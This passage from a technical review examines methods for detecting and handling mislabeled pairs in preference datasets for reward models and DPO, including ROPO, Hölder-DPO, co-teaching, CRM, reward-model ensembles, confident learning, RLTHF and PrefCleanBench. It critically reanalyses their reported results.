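*ROPO* tested its parts separately with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. With 40% of labels flipped, replacing DPO's loss raised the win rate from 82.67% to 86.34%, filtering then raised it to 88.07%, and the replacement pairs lowered it to 87.70%. These results suggest that the new loss helped about twice as much as filtering, although *ROPO* calls filtering the most effective part.

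### Hölder-DPO: an estimate of how much to remove

ROPO requires choosing what share of the data to remove. The paper recommends 20%, partly because earlier work estimated preference noise at 20 to 30%. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) tried to estimate that share from the noisy data in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*. To do so, they first needed a loss that extreme outliers could not distort.

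The redescending criterion comes from robust statistics. An influence function measures how far a small amount of contamination moves the trained parameters, and a loss is "redescending" if this influence falls to zero as the outlier becomes more extreme. DPO's loss is not redescending because its gradient weight approaches 1 when the model strongly contradicts a label. The losses of cDPO, rDPO and two other variants provably fail the criterion as well.

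With p = σ(m), the model's probability for the recorded label, the Hölder-DPO loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{H}=-(1+\gamma)\,p^{\gamma}+\gamma\,p^{1+\gamma}$$

Differentiating it gives a gradient weight of γ(1 + γ)pᵞ(1 − p)². The factor pᵞ makes the weight approach zero as p, the probability the model assigns to the label, approaches zero.

Fujisawa and colleagues used γ = 2 throughout their main experiments. At that value, the losses for a label and its opposite always sum to −1, so Hölder-DPO is a symmetric loss, although the paper does not describe it that way. This symmetry alone explains why it tolerates random flips even when the flip rate is unknown. Hölder-DPO also shares the weakness of other symmetric losses, which treat every narrow majority as unanimous.

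After training, the method estimates the flip rate from the model's probabilities for the recorded labels. Their formula simplifies to

$$\hat\varepsilon=1-\frac{\overline{p}\;\cdot\;\overline{p^{\gamma}}}{\overline{p^{1+\gamma}}}$$

where a bar means the average over all pairs. If the model is certain that 30% of the labels are wrong and the others right, the averages are all 0.7 and the estimate is 30%. The method then flags that share of pairs, starting with the lowest p.

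The estimate assumes that a model of the true preferences would give flipped labels almost no probability. This is true only if nearly everyone agrees on the right answer. The method therefore counts genuine minority opinions as errors, as UDPO does with its upper bound.

In tests with injected noise, the estimate was good in some settings and far too low in others. On HH_Golden, the variant of Anthropic's data with a much clearer gap between responses, it was almost perfect for flip rates up to 40%. On film reviews, it was accurate up to 20% and then levelled off. The table shows the film-review results with 40% of labels flipped. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of flipped labels left after removing the flagged pairs.

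| γ | Estimated flip rate | Flagged pairs that were flips | Flips left in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 64% | 32% |
| 2 | 23.7% | 93% | 24% |
| 4 | 30.8% | 89% | 18% |
| 6 | 41.2% | 83% | 10% |
| 8 | 43.8% | 79% | 10% |

A developer who knew the true rate could choose γ = 6, but would then have no need to estimate the rate. At the default setting, the method was precise but missed almost half of the flips.

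This makes the result on Anthropic's original HH data hard to interpret. Fujisawa and colleagues estimated that about 25% of its labels were wrong, but the same setting gave a similar estimate for film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped. They note that the figure agrees with earlier reports of noise in the dataset. One of those reports, by Wang and colleagues, counted labels that ten reward models disagreed with. That is a similar measurement, and it can't confirm that the labels are wrong.

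Removing the flagged pairs improved the win rate of every retrained method, and DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. Many of the removed pairs were responses to requests that a model should refuse, and often neither response refused. Reversing the label on such a pair would not help much, so removing it seems better.

### Confirmation bias and a second model

A model that selects its own training data can reinforce its mistakes, a problem called confirmation bias. When its prediction matches a flipped label, it keeps the pair, and training on that pair strengthens the wrong prediction. It also drops correctly labeled pairs that it predicts wrongly, which removes the evidence that could have corrected it.

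Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, proposed a second network as the remedy. From the same batch of images, each network selects those on which its own loss is lowest, and the other network trains on them. The two start from different random parameters, so they should make somewhat different mistakes. The researchers compare this to students who find errors in a classmate's exam more easily than in their own.

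Co-teaching keeps every image at first, then drops a gradually increasing share over ten passes through the data, so that the networks learn the common patterns before the filter relies on their losses. Han and colleagues set the final share of dropped images to the known noise level in their experiments.

On handwritten digits, they flipped 45% of the labels so that every wrong label for a given digit was the same other digit. Ordinary training reached 56.5% accuracy, a single network that filtered its own data reached 80.9%, and co-teaching reached 87.6%. When they flipped half the labels and spread the errors over all the other digits, the figures were 66.1%, 90.1% and 91.3%. The 45% test is closer to preference data, because a preference pair has only one possible wrong label. In that test, most of the gain came from filtering with one network, which added 24.4 points, while the second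 network added another 6.7.

*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) extends the exchange to three reward models. Model 1 selects data for model 2, model 2 for model 3, and model 3 for model 1. Each selects the 60% of pairs with the lowest loss. The researchers justify using three models partly because an odd number avoids ties, but ties can't occur because the models never vote.

TREND trains simulated robot arms, not language models, and its preference data are pairs of short movement clips. In a hammering task with 40% of labels flipped, about 80% of the labels that the models selected for each other were correct. In the same task, models that filtered their own data did worse than models that exchanged it, but better than models with no filter.

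The exchange alone was not enough for good performance. In a button-pressing task with 40% of the labels flipped, the unfiltered method failed completely, and the three-model filter raised the success rate to about 40%. Adding one expert demonstration raised it to about 90%. Like a trusted set, the demonstration supplied information that did not come from the noisy labels.

### Robust, non-robust and ambiguous pairs

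Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM) applies the exchange to reward models for language. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) first recorded how each pair's loss changed during ordinary training on about 17,000 dialogues from HH-RLHF. They called pairs with a low average loss "robust", those with a high average loss "non-robust", and those whose loss varied strongly "ambiguous".

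The robust, non-robust and ambiguous groups each contain half of the dataset. The robust group is the half with the lower average loss, and the non-robust group is the other half. The ambiguous group is the half with the most variable loss, so every ambiguous pair also belongs to one of the other two groups, although the names suggest three separate kinds of data. Because the groups are always half of the dataset, their sizes can't be used to estimate how many labels are wrong.

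Some non-robust labels look wrong. In one pair, the user asks where to hide evidence, and the chosen response gives advice while the rejected one refuses. One of the ambiguous pairs contains two reasonable sets of pizza-making instructions, and it isn't clear that either label would be an error.

The researchers trained a reward model on each group and used each one to train a language model. GPT-4 then compared the language models' responses, and its judgments are shown here as percentages of wins and losses.

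| Training data | Helpfulness, won | Helpfulness, lost | Harmlessness, won | Harmlessness, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust half | 40.7 | 21.6 | 64.3 | 17.7 |
| All pairs | 32.0 | 25.0 | 40.3 | 20.7 |
| Non-robust half | 20.3 | 30.0 | 34.0 | 20.0 |
| Ambiguous half | 25.3 | 47.4 | 23.3 | 18.0 |

Training on the robust half gave better results than training on the full dataset, which supports the small-loss criterion. But the model trained on the non-robust half also won more often than it lost on harmlessness. If most of that half's labels were reversed, training on it should have made the model more harmful. A filter that removed the whole half would probably discard many useful labels.

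### How CRM exchanges and orders the data

CRM trains two reward models at once. At the start of each pass through the data, it ranks all pairs by one model's margin, then trains on them in order from the highest margin (easy pairs) to the lowest (hard pairs). This order is meant to keep the two models about equally good at judging pairs.

Within each batch, each model removes the share η of pairs with the highest loss, and the other model trains on the rest. Zhang and colleagues set η to 0.2 in the tests with no added flips or 20% flips, and to 0.3 in the test with 40% flips. Without the ordering, the method is close to co-teaching.

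CRM's ranking and filtering don't fit together very well. HH-RLHF has 161,000 training pairs and a batch has 64, so if the batches follow the ranking, all the pairs in one batch start with nearly the same margin. CRM still drops 30% of every batch, so it loses 30% of the easiest pairs, whose labels are probably correct, while keeping 70% of the hardest. If 83% of the labels in a late batch were wrong, 76% of the labels it kept would be wrong even if it dropped only wrong ones.

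The published algorithm also ranks the data before any training. At that point the reward model has not yet been trained on preferences, so the first ranking should be close to random. Training ran for two passes, so only the second pass had a meaningful order.

### What improved the scores

The main test used two 3-billion-parameter Llama models, trained on HH-RLHF and evaluated on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. The table gives accuracy in percent for CRM and simpler versions.

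| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 66.53 | 65.78 | 64.42 |
| One model, filtering by its own loss | 71.24 | 70.39 | 67.56 |
| One model, ordering without filtering | 73.72 | 72.62 | 71.50 |
| Two models, exchange without ordering | 75.06 | 74.11 | 72.25 |
| CRM, exchange and ordering | 77.63 | 76.19 | 74.36 |

With 40% of the labels flipped, filtering by a model's own loss scored 67.56, while ordering the data and removing nothing scored 71.50. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to confirmation bias. Self-filtering still beat the standard model (64.42), as it did in the robot and digit experiments. The paper doesn't make clear whether the self-filtering version also ordered the data. If it did, adding the filter lowered the score; otherwise, the filter improved on the standard model, but by less than ordering did.

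Apart from confirmation bias, a single model's filter could also cause a drop by discarding data almost at random. In an ordered dataset, the model has little basis for choosing among pairs that it has just given similar margins.

The evidence for using a second model is stronger. Exchanging data between two models without ordering beat self-filtering by 4.7 points with 40% of labels flipped and by 3.8 points with none flipped. This comparison favors exchange whichever way the self-filtering version worked.

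Combining the scores of two independently trained models at test time produced a smaller gain than CRM. On HH-RLHF without added flips, this ensemble scored 68.79, 2.3 points above the standard model, while the two CRM models scored 76.42 and 77.63 individually. The comparison did not test using an ensemble to find bad training labels.

When 40% of the labels are flipped, just ordering the pairs from easy to hard accounts for 7.1 of CRM's 9.9-point gain, although it leaves every wrong label in the data. This may be because developers usually lower the learning rate during training, so the hard pairs at the end have less influence. If so, ordering acts as a mild form of reweighting.

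### A gain mostly in reasoning

The overall RewardBench score hides large differences between categories. These are the results with 40% flips:

| Model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.43 | 44.08 | 71.19 | 72.49 | 64.42 |
| CRM | 85.20 | 34.92 | 68.87 | 86.15 | 74.36 |

CRM gained almost 14 points in reasoning but lost nine in hard chat, where it did much worse than guessing. It also lost two points in safety, although HH-RLHF covers harmlessness as well as helpfulness. CRM's plain average across the four categories is 68.8, only 1.5 points above the standard model's 67.3.

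The overall scores are also hard to reconcile with the category scores. With any weighting of the four categories that gives the standard model 64.42, CRM could score at most 71.6. Either the overall score includes something else or one of the numbers is wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, the standard model trained on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped has exactly the same five scores as the one trained on unflipped HH-RLHF, which is almost certainly a copying error.

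Reasoning scores seem to be a poor measure of label cleaning in this experiment. The standard model's score in that category rose from 63.62 with no added flips to 70.32 with 20% and 72.49 with 40%, even though wrong labels should not have helped.

CRM's accuracy advantage over the standard model was more modest on HH-RLHF's own test pairs. It was 4.3 points with no added flips, 4.0 with 20% and 1.1 with 40%, so CRM helped least when the most labels were wrong. The small gain at 40% may be close to the most that the labels allow. If 24.5% of the original labels are already wrong, as the earlier calculation from Anthropic's agreement rate suggests, flipping 40% at random leaves about 45% wrong, so correct labels only slightly outnumber wrong ones.

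Two other results look more like the effect of a filter. On Skywork-Reward, a curated dataset of 80,000 pairs that presumably has fewer errors to begin with, CRM improved the RewardBench score by 2.3 points without added flips, 9.4 with 20% and 8.8 with 40%. The researchers also used the exchange to train two language models directly with DPO. On Arena-Hard, CRM's wins exceeded its losses against ordinary DPO by 6 percentage points without added flips, 17 with 20% and 37 with 40%.

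Zhang and colleagues also tested other noise-tolerant losses, including ROPO's. The reward model trained with ROPO's loss on HH-RLHF scored 72.89 on RewardBench with 20% of the labels flipped and 51.27, little better than guessing, with 40% flipped. ROPO's own paper reported almost no decline at 40%, but its experiments trained language models, not reward models, and used other datasets. So neither result is a reliable guide to how ROPO would perform in a new setting.

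### Detection and cost

To measure detection directly, the researchers selected the 40% of pairs with the highest final loss from a dataset, apparently Skywork-Reward, in which 40% of pairs were flipped. Flipped pairs made up 83% of CRM's selection, 78% of the standard model's and 40% of a random selection. Because each selection was as large as the number of flipped pairs in the dataset, these percentages are also the shares of all flipped pairs that each method found.

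Removing the pairs CRM selects would leave 11% wrong labels, compared with 15% for the standard model's selection. One ordinary reward model would therefore achieve most of the reduction from the original 40%, even though it trained on every flipped label. CRM's additional advantage is much smaller than the difference in RewardBench scores suggests. It was also measured on random flips, which the small-loss criterion is best suited to detect.

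Training a pair of 3-billion-parameter Qwen models with CRM took 2.60 times the computation, 2.00 times the memory and 2.20 times the time of training one such model. A standard 7-billion-parameter model took 2.33 times the computation and memory and 2.40 times the time, but scored 72.96 on RewardBench, compared with 77.22 for CRM. After training, developers keep whichever CRM model does better on held-out data, so using it takes no more computation or memory than using an ordinary reward model.

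That comparison somewhat favours CRM, because the larger model didn't use the ordering. For the Llama models without added flips, ordering improved a single model by 7.2 points, compared with 11.1 for CRM. Ordering needs only an extra scoring pass before each round of training.

Pairing models from different families, rather than two copies of the same model, has given mixed results. It should help if the exchange is useful because the models make different mistakes. A 3-billion-parameter Llama and a Qwen of the same size scored 78.76, slightly more than two Llamas (77.63) or two Qwens (77.22). But an 8-billion-parameter Llama with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored 85.12, less than two of those Qwens (86.17). Both models in any pair also learn from the same labels, so an error that most annotators share can affect both.

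### Choosing how much to remove

CRM's removal share has to be set by hand, and the result depends on it. With 40% flips, the four values that Zhang and colleagues tried gave these scores:

| Removal share η | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69.76 |
| 0.2 | 73.61 |
| 0.3 | 74.36 |
| 0.4 | 69.79 |

Ordering without filtering scored 71.50, which was better than CRM at two of the four settings, including 0.4, the true rate of injected flips. With 20% flips, by contrast, settings from 0.1 to 0.3 scored within a point of each other, and 0.4 scored about five points lower.

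To estimate the noise rate in practice, the researchers suggest having human experts or a stronger language model re-annotate a random 5% of the data. That estimate would be no more reliable than the new labels, and even a perfect estimate wouldn't determine how much data to remove. In the test above, setting η to the exact rate of injected flips would have produced a score 4.6 points below that of the best setting.

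For HH-RLHF, 5% is about 8,000 pairs. Driss and colleagues used 250 verified pairs to set the weights for a whole dataset, so anyone who can re-annotate 8,000 pairs could use them as a trusted set rather than just to estimate one number.

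## Agreement among reward models trained on the same noisy data

CRM uses two reward models that select training data for each other. A simpler approach is to train several models on the whole dataset and average their margins for each pair. This approach dates to a January 2024 study by Wang and colleagues at Fudan University, which is also the source of the earlier example of the singer's address.

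### Ten models, one set of labels

Wang and colleagues set aside 10% of the roughly 170,000 pairs in HH-RLHF for validation and trained ten reward models on the rest. All ten started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and learned from the same labels. Only the order of the training pairs differed. With d_{i,k} as the margin that model k gives pair i, and M = 10 models, the mean and the spread of the margin are

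$$\hat\mu_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}d_{i,k},\qquad \hat\sigma_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\big(d_{i,k}-\hat\mu_i\big)^2}$$

The mean margin was negative for about 25% of the training pairs. One of these pairs is very likely mislabeled. The user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the chosen response is just "That's a tough one", while the rejected one recommends splitting up the material, reviewing it regularly and resting well. The mean margin for this pair is −5.86, which gives the recorded label a probability of 0.3% under the Bradley-Terry model.

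The spread was less useful. When the researchers sorted the pairs by mean margin, the spread was lowest in the middle and rose towards both ends. They suggest that strong preferences and serious errors are hard for models to score consistently. A simpler explanation may be that the models' scores differ in scale. If one model's scores are all 10% larger than another's, their margins differ by 0.9 on a pair with a margin of 9 and hardly at all on a pair near zero. The three published examples fit this quite well, with a spread of 0.99 for the address (mean 9.16), 0.75 for the test (−5.86) and 0.22 for the running routine (0.0027). Either way, a large spread can't identify wrong labels, because the pairs with the most clearly correct labels also have a large spread.

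### The comparison with GPT-4

To check the mean margin, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation pairs, which none of the ten models had trained on. They sorted these pairs by mean margin and compared the recorded labels with GPT-4's in groups of 500. The labels matched on 16.4% of the pairs in the lowest group, 54.4% near zero and 95.6% in the highest group.

According to the study's best evidence, the labels that the ten models dispute most strongly are probably wrong, unless GPT-4 and the reward models make the same mistakes.

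But the 500 pairs in the lowest group are only about 3% of the validation set, and the 25% of pairs with a negative mean include many milder cases. The recorded labels' agreement with GPT-4 must rise from 16% in the lowest group to about 54% near a mean of zero. If the rise is even, agreement averages about 35% across the pairs with a negative mean. Flipping all of their labels would then correct 65% and spoil 35%, even if GPT-4 is always right. That is still an improvement, but a much smaller one than the lowest group suggests.

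### Training on one tenth at a time

The researchers also divided the training data into tenths by mean margin, trained a new reward model on each and measured its accuracy on the validation set. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, those trained on the next two were right about half the time, and those trained on the remaining tenths were all useful. Flipping the labels in the two lowest tenths and training again improved accuracy considerably, which the researchers took as confirmation that many of those labels were wrong.

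The test can't really confirm that, because how the pairs were selected almost guarantees the result. The lowest tenths contain the labels that contradict whatever pattern the rest of the data follows. A model trained only on them learns the opposite pattern, so it does badly on validation labels that follow the usual one.

If most annotators prefer responses with broken links, as some crowdworkers did, the reward models learn to score responses with links higher. The pairs with negative margins then include those where a careful annotator clicked on the link and chose the other response. A model trained on these careful labels would score below chance against the majority's validation labels. Flipping the careful labels would raise its score, even though each flip would replace a correct label with a wrong one.

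Training on the highest tenth alone did not give the best results. The training loss quickly fell to zero while the validation loss rose, and the researchers concluded that the model had picked up superficial patterns. Pairs like the one about the singer's address are easy, and a model can get most of them right by recognising a refusal. So a filter that keeps only the labels on which the models agree most strongly would lose much of what a model can learn from the harder pairs.

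### Flipping, soft labels and adaptive margins

Wang and colleagues tried several treatments. One was to flip the labels with the lowest mean margins. Another was soft labels, which apply cDPO's smoothing formula to a chosen group of pairs. In training on the full dataset, that group was the pairs with a negative mean. The adaptive margin changes the loss for every pair:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)-\hat\mu_i\big)$$

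(The paper prints the term μ̂ outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training. This is presumably a slip, since the text describes a margin that the scores have to exceed.)

If m is the new model's margin on a pair, the gradient weight becomes σ(μ̂ − m) instead of σ(−m). Once m equals the ten earlier models' average margin, μ̂, the weight is 0.5 whatever that margin is, so disputed labels no longer have more weight than undisputed ones.

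The adaptive margin also makes the model more confident. In the running example, where response A gets 70% of the recorded labels, an ensemble that has learned this share exactly gives A a margin of 0.85. To fit the same labels, the new model has to exceed that margin by another 0.85, which raises its preference for A to 84%. As with rDPO's correction, the extra confidence helps only if the labels for B are mistakes.

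On the strongest tenth of pairs, soft labels kept the training loss from falling to zero and improved accuracy, especially when combined with the adaptive margin. On pairs with a mean near zero, soft labels did almost nothing and the adaptive margin helped slightly.

For the full dataset, the researchers compared an untreated reward model with four versions that used flipping, the adaptive margin, flipping with the margin, and soft labels with the margin. They validated the models on three sets of labels: the original labels, GPT-4's labels, and the labels of only those pairs on which the two agreed. On the original labels, the untreated model and the one with only the adaptive margin did best, but they peaked after about 4,500 updates, roughly one pass through the data, and then declined. On the other two sets, the accuracy of these two models fluctuated, while the versions with flipping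 or soft labels were steadier and did better overall.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the first two models had overfitted to noise in the original labels. They may be right, and the decline after 4,500 updates does look like overfitting. But the same decline would appear if flipping labels had moved the reward model away from the annotators' preferences and towards GPT-4's. The third set can't distinguish between these explanations because it leaves out every pair on which GPT-4 and the annotators disagree.

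### Effects on reinforcement learning

The researchers then used each reward model to train a language model, omitting the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model so that differences between the reward models would be easier to see. With the untreated or margin-only reward model, the language model's distance from its starting point rose sharply late in training and fluctuated heavily. With flipping or soft labels, it grew steadily, and the perplexity of the model's answers stayed fairly stable.

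Steadier training is useful in practice, but it is weak evidence that the flipped labels were wrong. Flipping removes labels that conflict with the rest of the data, and a more consistent dataset probably gives a smoother reward whether or not its labels are correct.

GPT-4 also compared the trained models' answers. All four treatments clearly improved harmlessness, including the adaptive margin on its own, which leaves every label in place. Helpfulness improved less. Each comparison used only 100 prompts, so sampling error alone is around ten percentage points. Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful prompts may have had noisier labels, and they acknowledge that their evaluation was incomplete and covered only one model size.

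### When more votes help

An average over ten models seems more trustworthy than one model's verdict. The reasoning comes from the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. As Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, states it, if every voter is right more often than not and votes independently, a majority becomes more accurate as voters join and approaches certainty. For five judges who are each right with probability a, the majority is right with probability

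$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}a^k(1-a)^{5-k}$$

If five judges are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 75% of the time, and the other four judges add nothing to the first. If each judge is right only 40% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right just 32% of the time, which is worse than a single judge. This matters for instance-dependent noise, where a common habit can mislead most annotators on some pairs. Models trained on their labels will usually be wrong on those pairs too, and voting makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

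Real judges tend to fall between independence and complete overlap. A standard way to express this is the effective number of judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. However many judges join, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

Kohli measured ρ for nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority choice of 100 people served as the correct answer. ρ was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. If the models had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected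 99.99% if their errors were independent.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes, the Dawid-Skene method and weighting by accuracy, closed only 11% of the gap at most. The Dawid-Skene model assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the true answer, so it cannot detect a mistake that most of them share.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made a similar measurement on preference pairs. Their ten judges were five small open models, each with two different prompts. The average correlation was 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. This effective number describes how uncertain an average of the votes is, but it doesn't predict the majority's accuracy. In one of the paper's comparisons, three strong models counted as 1.4 independent judges and their majority was right 93.3% of the time, while a mixed group of eleven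 counted as 3.8 and was right 91.5% of the time.

### What ten models trained on the same labels share

The judges in those two studies were mostly different models. The ten reward models from Fudan were trained from the same starting model on the same labels, so their errors probably overlap more. Hossain and colleagues also trained two judges that differed only in their random seed, and their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. If the correlation were 0.38, ten judges would be equivalent to 2.3 independent ones. Calculating the figure for the Fudan models would require trusted labels.

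It helps to split each model's margin into parts:

$$d_{i,k}=t_i+b_i+e_{i,k}$$

Here tᵢ is the margin that a model of the true preferences would give pair i, bᵢ is an error that every model learns from the labels or inherits from the starting model, and e_{i,k} is the error due to model k's training order. Averaging over ten models reduces the training-order errors by a factor of about three (the square root of ten) if they are independent, but it doesn't change bᵢ. The spread σ̂ measures only the training-order errors. For the question about studying for a test, the mean margin is below zero by almost eight times σ̂, so another model trained in a different order would very likely also give a negative margin, but the sign could still be wrong because all the models share bᵢ.

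Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied this kind of overlap directly. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each into five reward models, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out preference pairs. On answers produced by other means, they often disagreed, and more so if they came from different pretraining runs. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, which is closest to the Fudan design, therefore gained less than one whose members differed in pretraining seed. When used to pick the best of several Reddit summaries, a single reward model chose summaries that beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the fine-tuning-seed ensemble and 90.0% for the pretraining-seed ensemble.

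Even in the more varied ensemble, the reward models shared some errors. About 8% of both the chosen and the rejected responses in the helpfulness data contained lists. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, about half of the language model's answers contained lists, because the reward models had all learned to give lists higher scores. In another case, every model in an ensemble gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the user.

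Eisenstein and colleagues also found that a larger reward model trained on the same preference data made the results look better than a language model that had never seen those data did. A reward model is thus a poor check on other reward models trained on the same labels.

These experiments concern new answers, not wrong labels in the training data. The shared errors are, if anything, a bigger problem for cleaning, because reward models agree with one another most on pairs like those they trained on.

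### How many of the disputed labels are wrong?

An ensemble can disagree with a label because either one is wrong, so the 25% of pairs with a negative mean do not imply that 25% of labels are flipped. If every pair has a correct answer and the ensemble's errors are independent of the label errors, each row below produces the same 25% of disputed labels.

| Ensemble right | Recorded labels wrong | Disputed labels that are wrong | Labels wrong after flipping all disputed ones |
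|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 19% | 68% | 10% |
| 85% | 14% | 49% | 15% |
| 80% | 8% | 27% | 20% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

If the ensemble were right 85% of the time, flipping the disputed labels would introduce slightly more errors than it fixed. The GPT-4 comparison gives a rough estimate that 65% of the disputed labels are wrong, which would put the ensemble's accuracy at about 90% if GPT-4 is always right. Flipping would then cut the label error rate by nearly half.

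The independence assumption is optimistic, though, because the models in the ensemble will agree on any errors they have all learned from the labels, as in the broken-links example.

### Scoring each pair with a model that never saw it

A model can also memorise the label of an individual pair. If that label is wrong, the pair still gets a positive margin, which hides the error. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) avoided this in *Confident Learning* with cross-validation. In their experiments, they divided a dataset into four parts, trained a model on three and used it to score the fourth. They repeated this until every example had a score from a model that had not trained on it.

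Confident learning also requires more than a disagreement between the model and the recorded label. For each class, it averages the probability that the model gives to that class across the examples labelled with it. It flags an example only if the probability of some other class reaches that other class's average. It then counts the flagged examples for each pair of recorded and suspected classes, uses these counts to estimate how often annotators confuse the classes, and removes the suspect examples. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the label "projectile".

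In preference data the two classes are interchangeable, so both thresholds should be the same. If the held-out models give recorded labels an average probability of 62%, confident learning would flag only pairs whose recorded label gets 38% or less, a margin of −0.49 or lower. Pairs with a margin just below zero, where the Fudan comparison found hardly any signal, would keep their labels.

The guarantees carry over less well. Northcutt and colleagues assume that every example has one true class and that the chance of an error depends only on that class. For preference pairs, this amounts to assuming that labels are flipped at random. If 70% of people really prefer response A and the model has learned this, the method with the threshold above flags every label for B, so it treats the minority's view as an error.

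Cross-validation also does not correct errors that run through the whole dataset. A model trained on three quarters of the pairs still learns that annotators like links, and its predictions will contradict the careful labels in the remaining quarter. Cross-validation protects against memorisation, which was probably not the main weakness of the Fudan study. Wang and colleagues report that their reward model improved almost equally on training and validation pairs during the first pass through the data.

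### RLTHF: a reward model's verdicts as the ground truth

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, followed the Fudan approach but relied on it much more heavily. To save human labour, their method uses GPT-4o to label all the pairs, then trains a reward model on those labels and ranks the pairs by its margin. People check a small number of pairs near the bottom, where the reward model tends to disagree with GPT-4o's label. The corrected labels and the most trusted of the remaining labels are used to train a new reward model, and the process repeats.

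The researchers took the "human" corrections for their experiments from existing datasets instead of hiring annotators. They worried that errors in those labels would penalise their method unfairly, so they trained a reward model on all the original human labels and flipped every label that disagreed with the model's predictions. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. The flipped labels then "serve as the ground truth for all experiments".

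Flipping every annotator label that differs from the reward model's prediction makes the whole dataset match that model's predictions, because the other labels matched already. One reward model's predictions therefore become the ground truth for every pair.

The "human annotations" in RLTHF's HH-RLHF experiment were a reward model's verdicts, which changes the meaning of the main results. With 6% of the annotations, RLTHF raised accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%, and a further reward model trained on the fully relabelled data reached 91.8%. For comparison, the largest reward model that Eisenstein and colleagues trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data matched 71.5% of the recorded human labels. An accuracy near 90% makes sense if the test labels also come from a reward model, since one reward model can predict another's verdicts far better than it can predict people's choices. The experiment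 shows that RLTHF can reproduce a reward model's preferences from few annotations, but not whether it would work as well with real annotators, who are less consistent.

In one of the paper's tests, five rounds of RLTHF on HH-RLHF without new annotations left accuracy at about 75%, where it had started. With annotations, accuracy rose to 87.7%. Xu and colleagues conclude that self-improvement alone is not enough. But they had produced their ground truth in much the same way, by using a reward model to change the labels it had been trained on, with no outside information.

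They did check the flipped labels in one way that doesn't depend on the reward model. They trained language models with DPO on the original and the flipped labels, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the answers with those of the starting model. These are the win rates, together with the result for labels produced by RLTHF from GPT-4o's initial labels:

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
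| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Flipped labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| RLTHF labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |

Each win rate comes from about 4,000 test prompts, so sampling error is around 1.5 points either way. The gain from flipping is clear on HH-RLHF but could easily be chance on TL;DR. Xu and colleagues infer that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled. That is plausible for HH-RLHF, but the gain may also have come from the labels being more consistent and therefore easier to learn from. They did not test whether removing the disputed pairs would have worked as well.

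The paper bases its claim to beat full human annotation on a comparison between RLTHF and the flipped labels, which it lists as "Human". RLTHF beats the original human labels by a wider margin, so the claim also holds against them if one accepts Claude's judgement. RLTHF's labels differ from the flipped ones on some pairs, and the paper's accuracy measure counts each difference as an error, yet RLTHF's labels produced the better language model. The researchers attribute this to noise that remains in human-annotated data. If they are right, the flipped labels they used as the ground truth still contain errors, and some of the disagreements they counted against RLTHF may have been corrections.

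## Agreement among outside judges: a benchmark of thirteen cleaning methods

Judges trained on other data are less likely to share the annotators' errors, so their disagreement with a label should be better evidence against it. Yeh and Li tested this idea alongside older methods in PrefCleanBench (NeurIPS 2025), which compares thirteen cleaning methods on four preference datasets.

### How the methods choose pairs

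Two of the methods use GPT-4o. It reads the prompt and both responses in random order and scores each response from 1 to 10 on qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and accuracy. If the rejected response scores higher, the method treats the label as wrong and either removes the pair or flips the label. If the scores are equal, the pair stays as it is.

Four methods use a committee of six public reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, where they score between 90.4 and 95.1. A model votes against a label if it gives the rejected response the higher score. The majority rule flags a pair when at least four of the six models vote against the label, and the unanimous rule requires all six votes. Each rule has one version that removes the flagged pairs and one that flips their labels. Judging by their names, three of the models share a base model, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2,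 so their votes are probably not fully independent.

Two other methods use the reward gap, the average margin from the Fudan study, but compute it with eight reward models instead of ten. They remove or flip a fixed share of the pairs, choosing those with the lowest margins.

The other five are heuristics. Two of them look only at the prompts. A small model gives each prompt tags that describe its content, and the filter keeps either the 6,000 prompts with the most tags or 6,000 prompts with varied tags. The last three use a measure called instruction-following difficulty, or IFD:

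$$\text{IFD}(x,y)=\frac{\text{PPL}(y\mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)}$$

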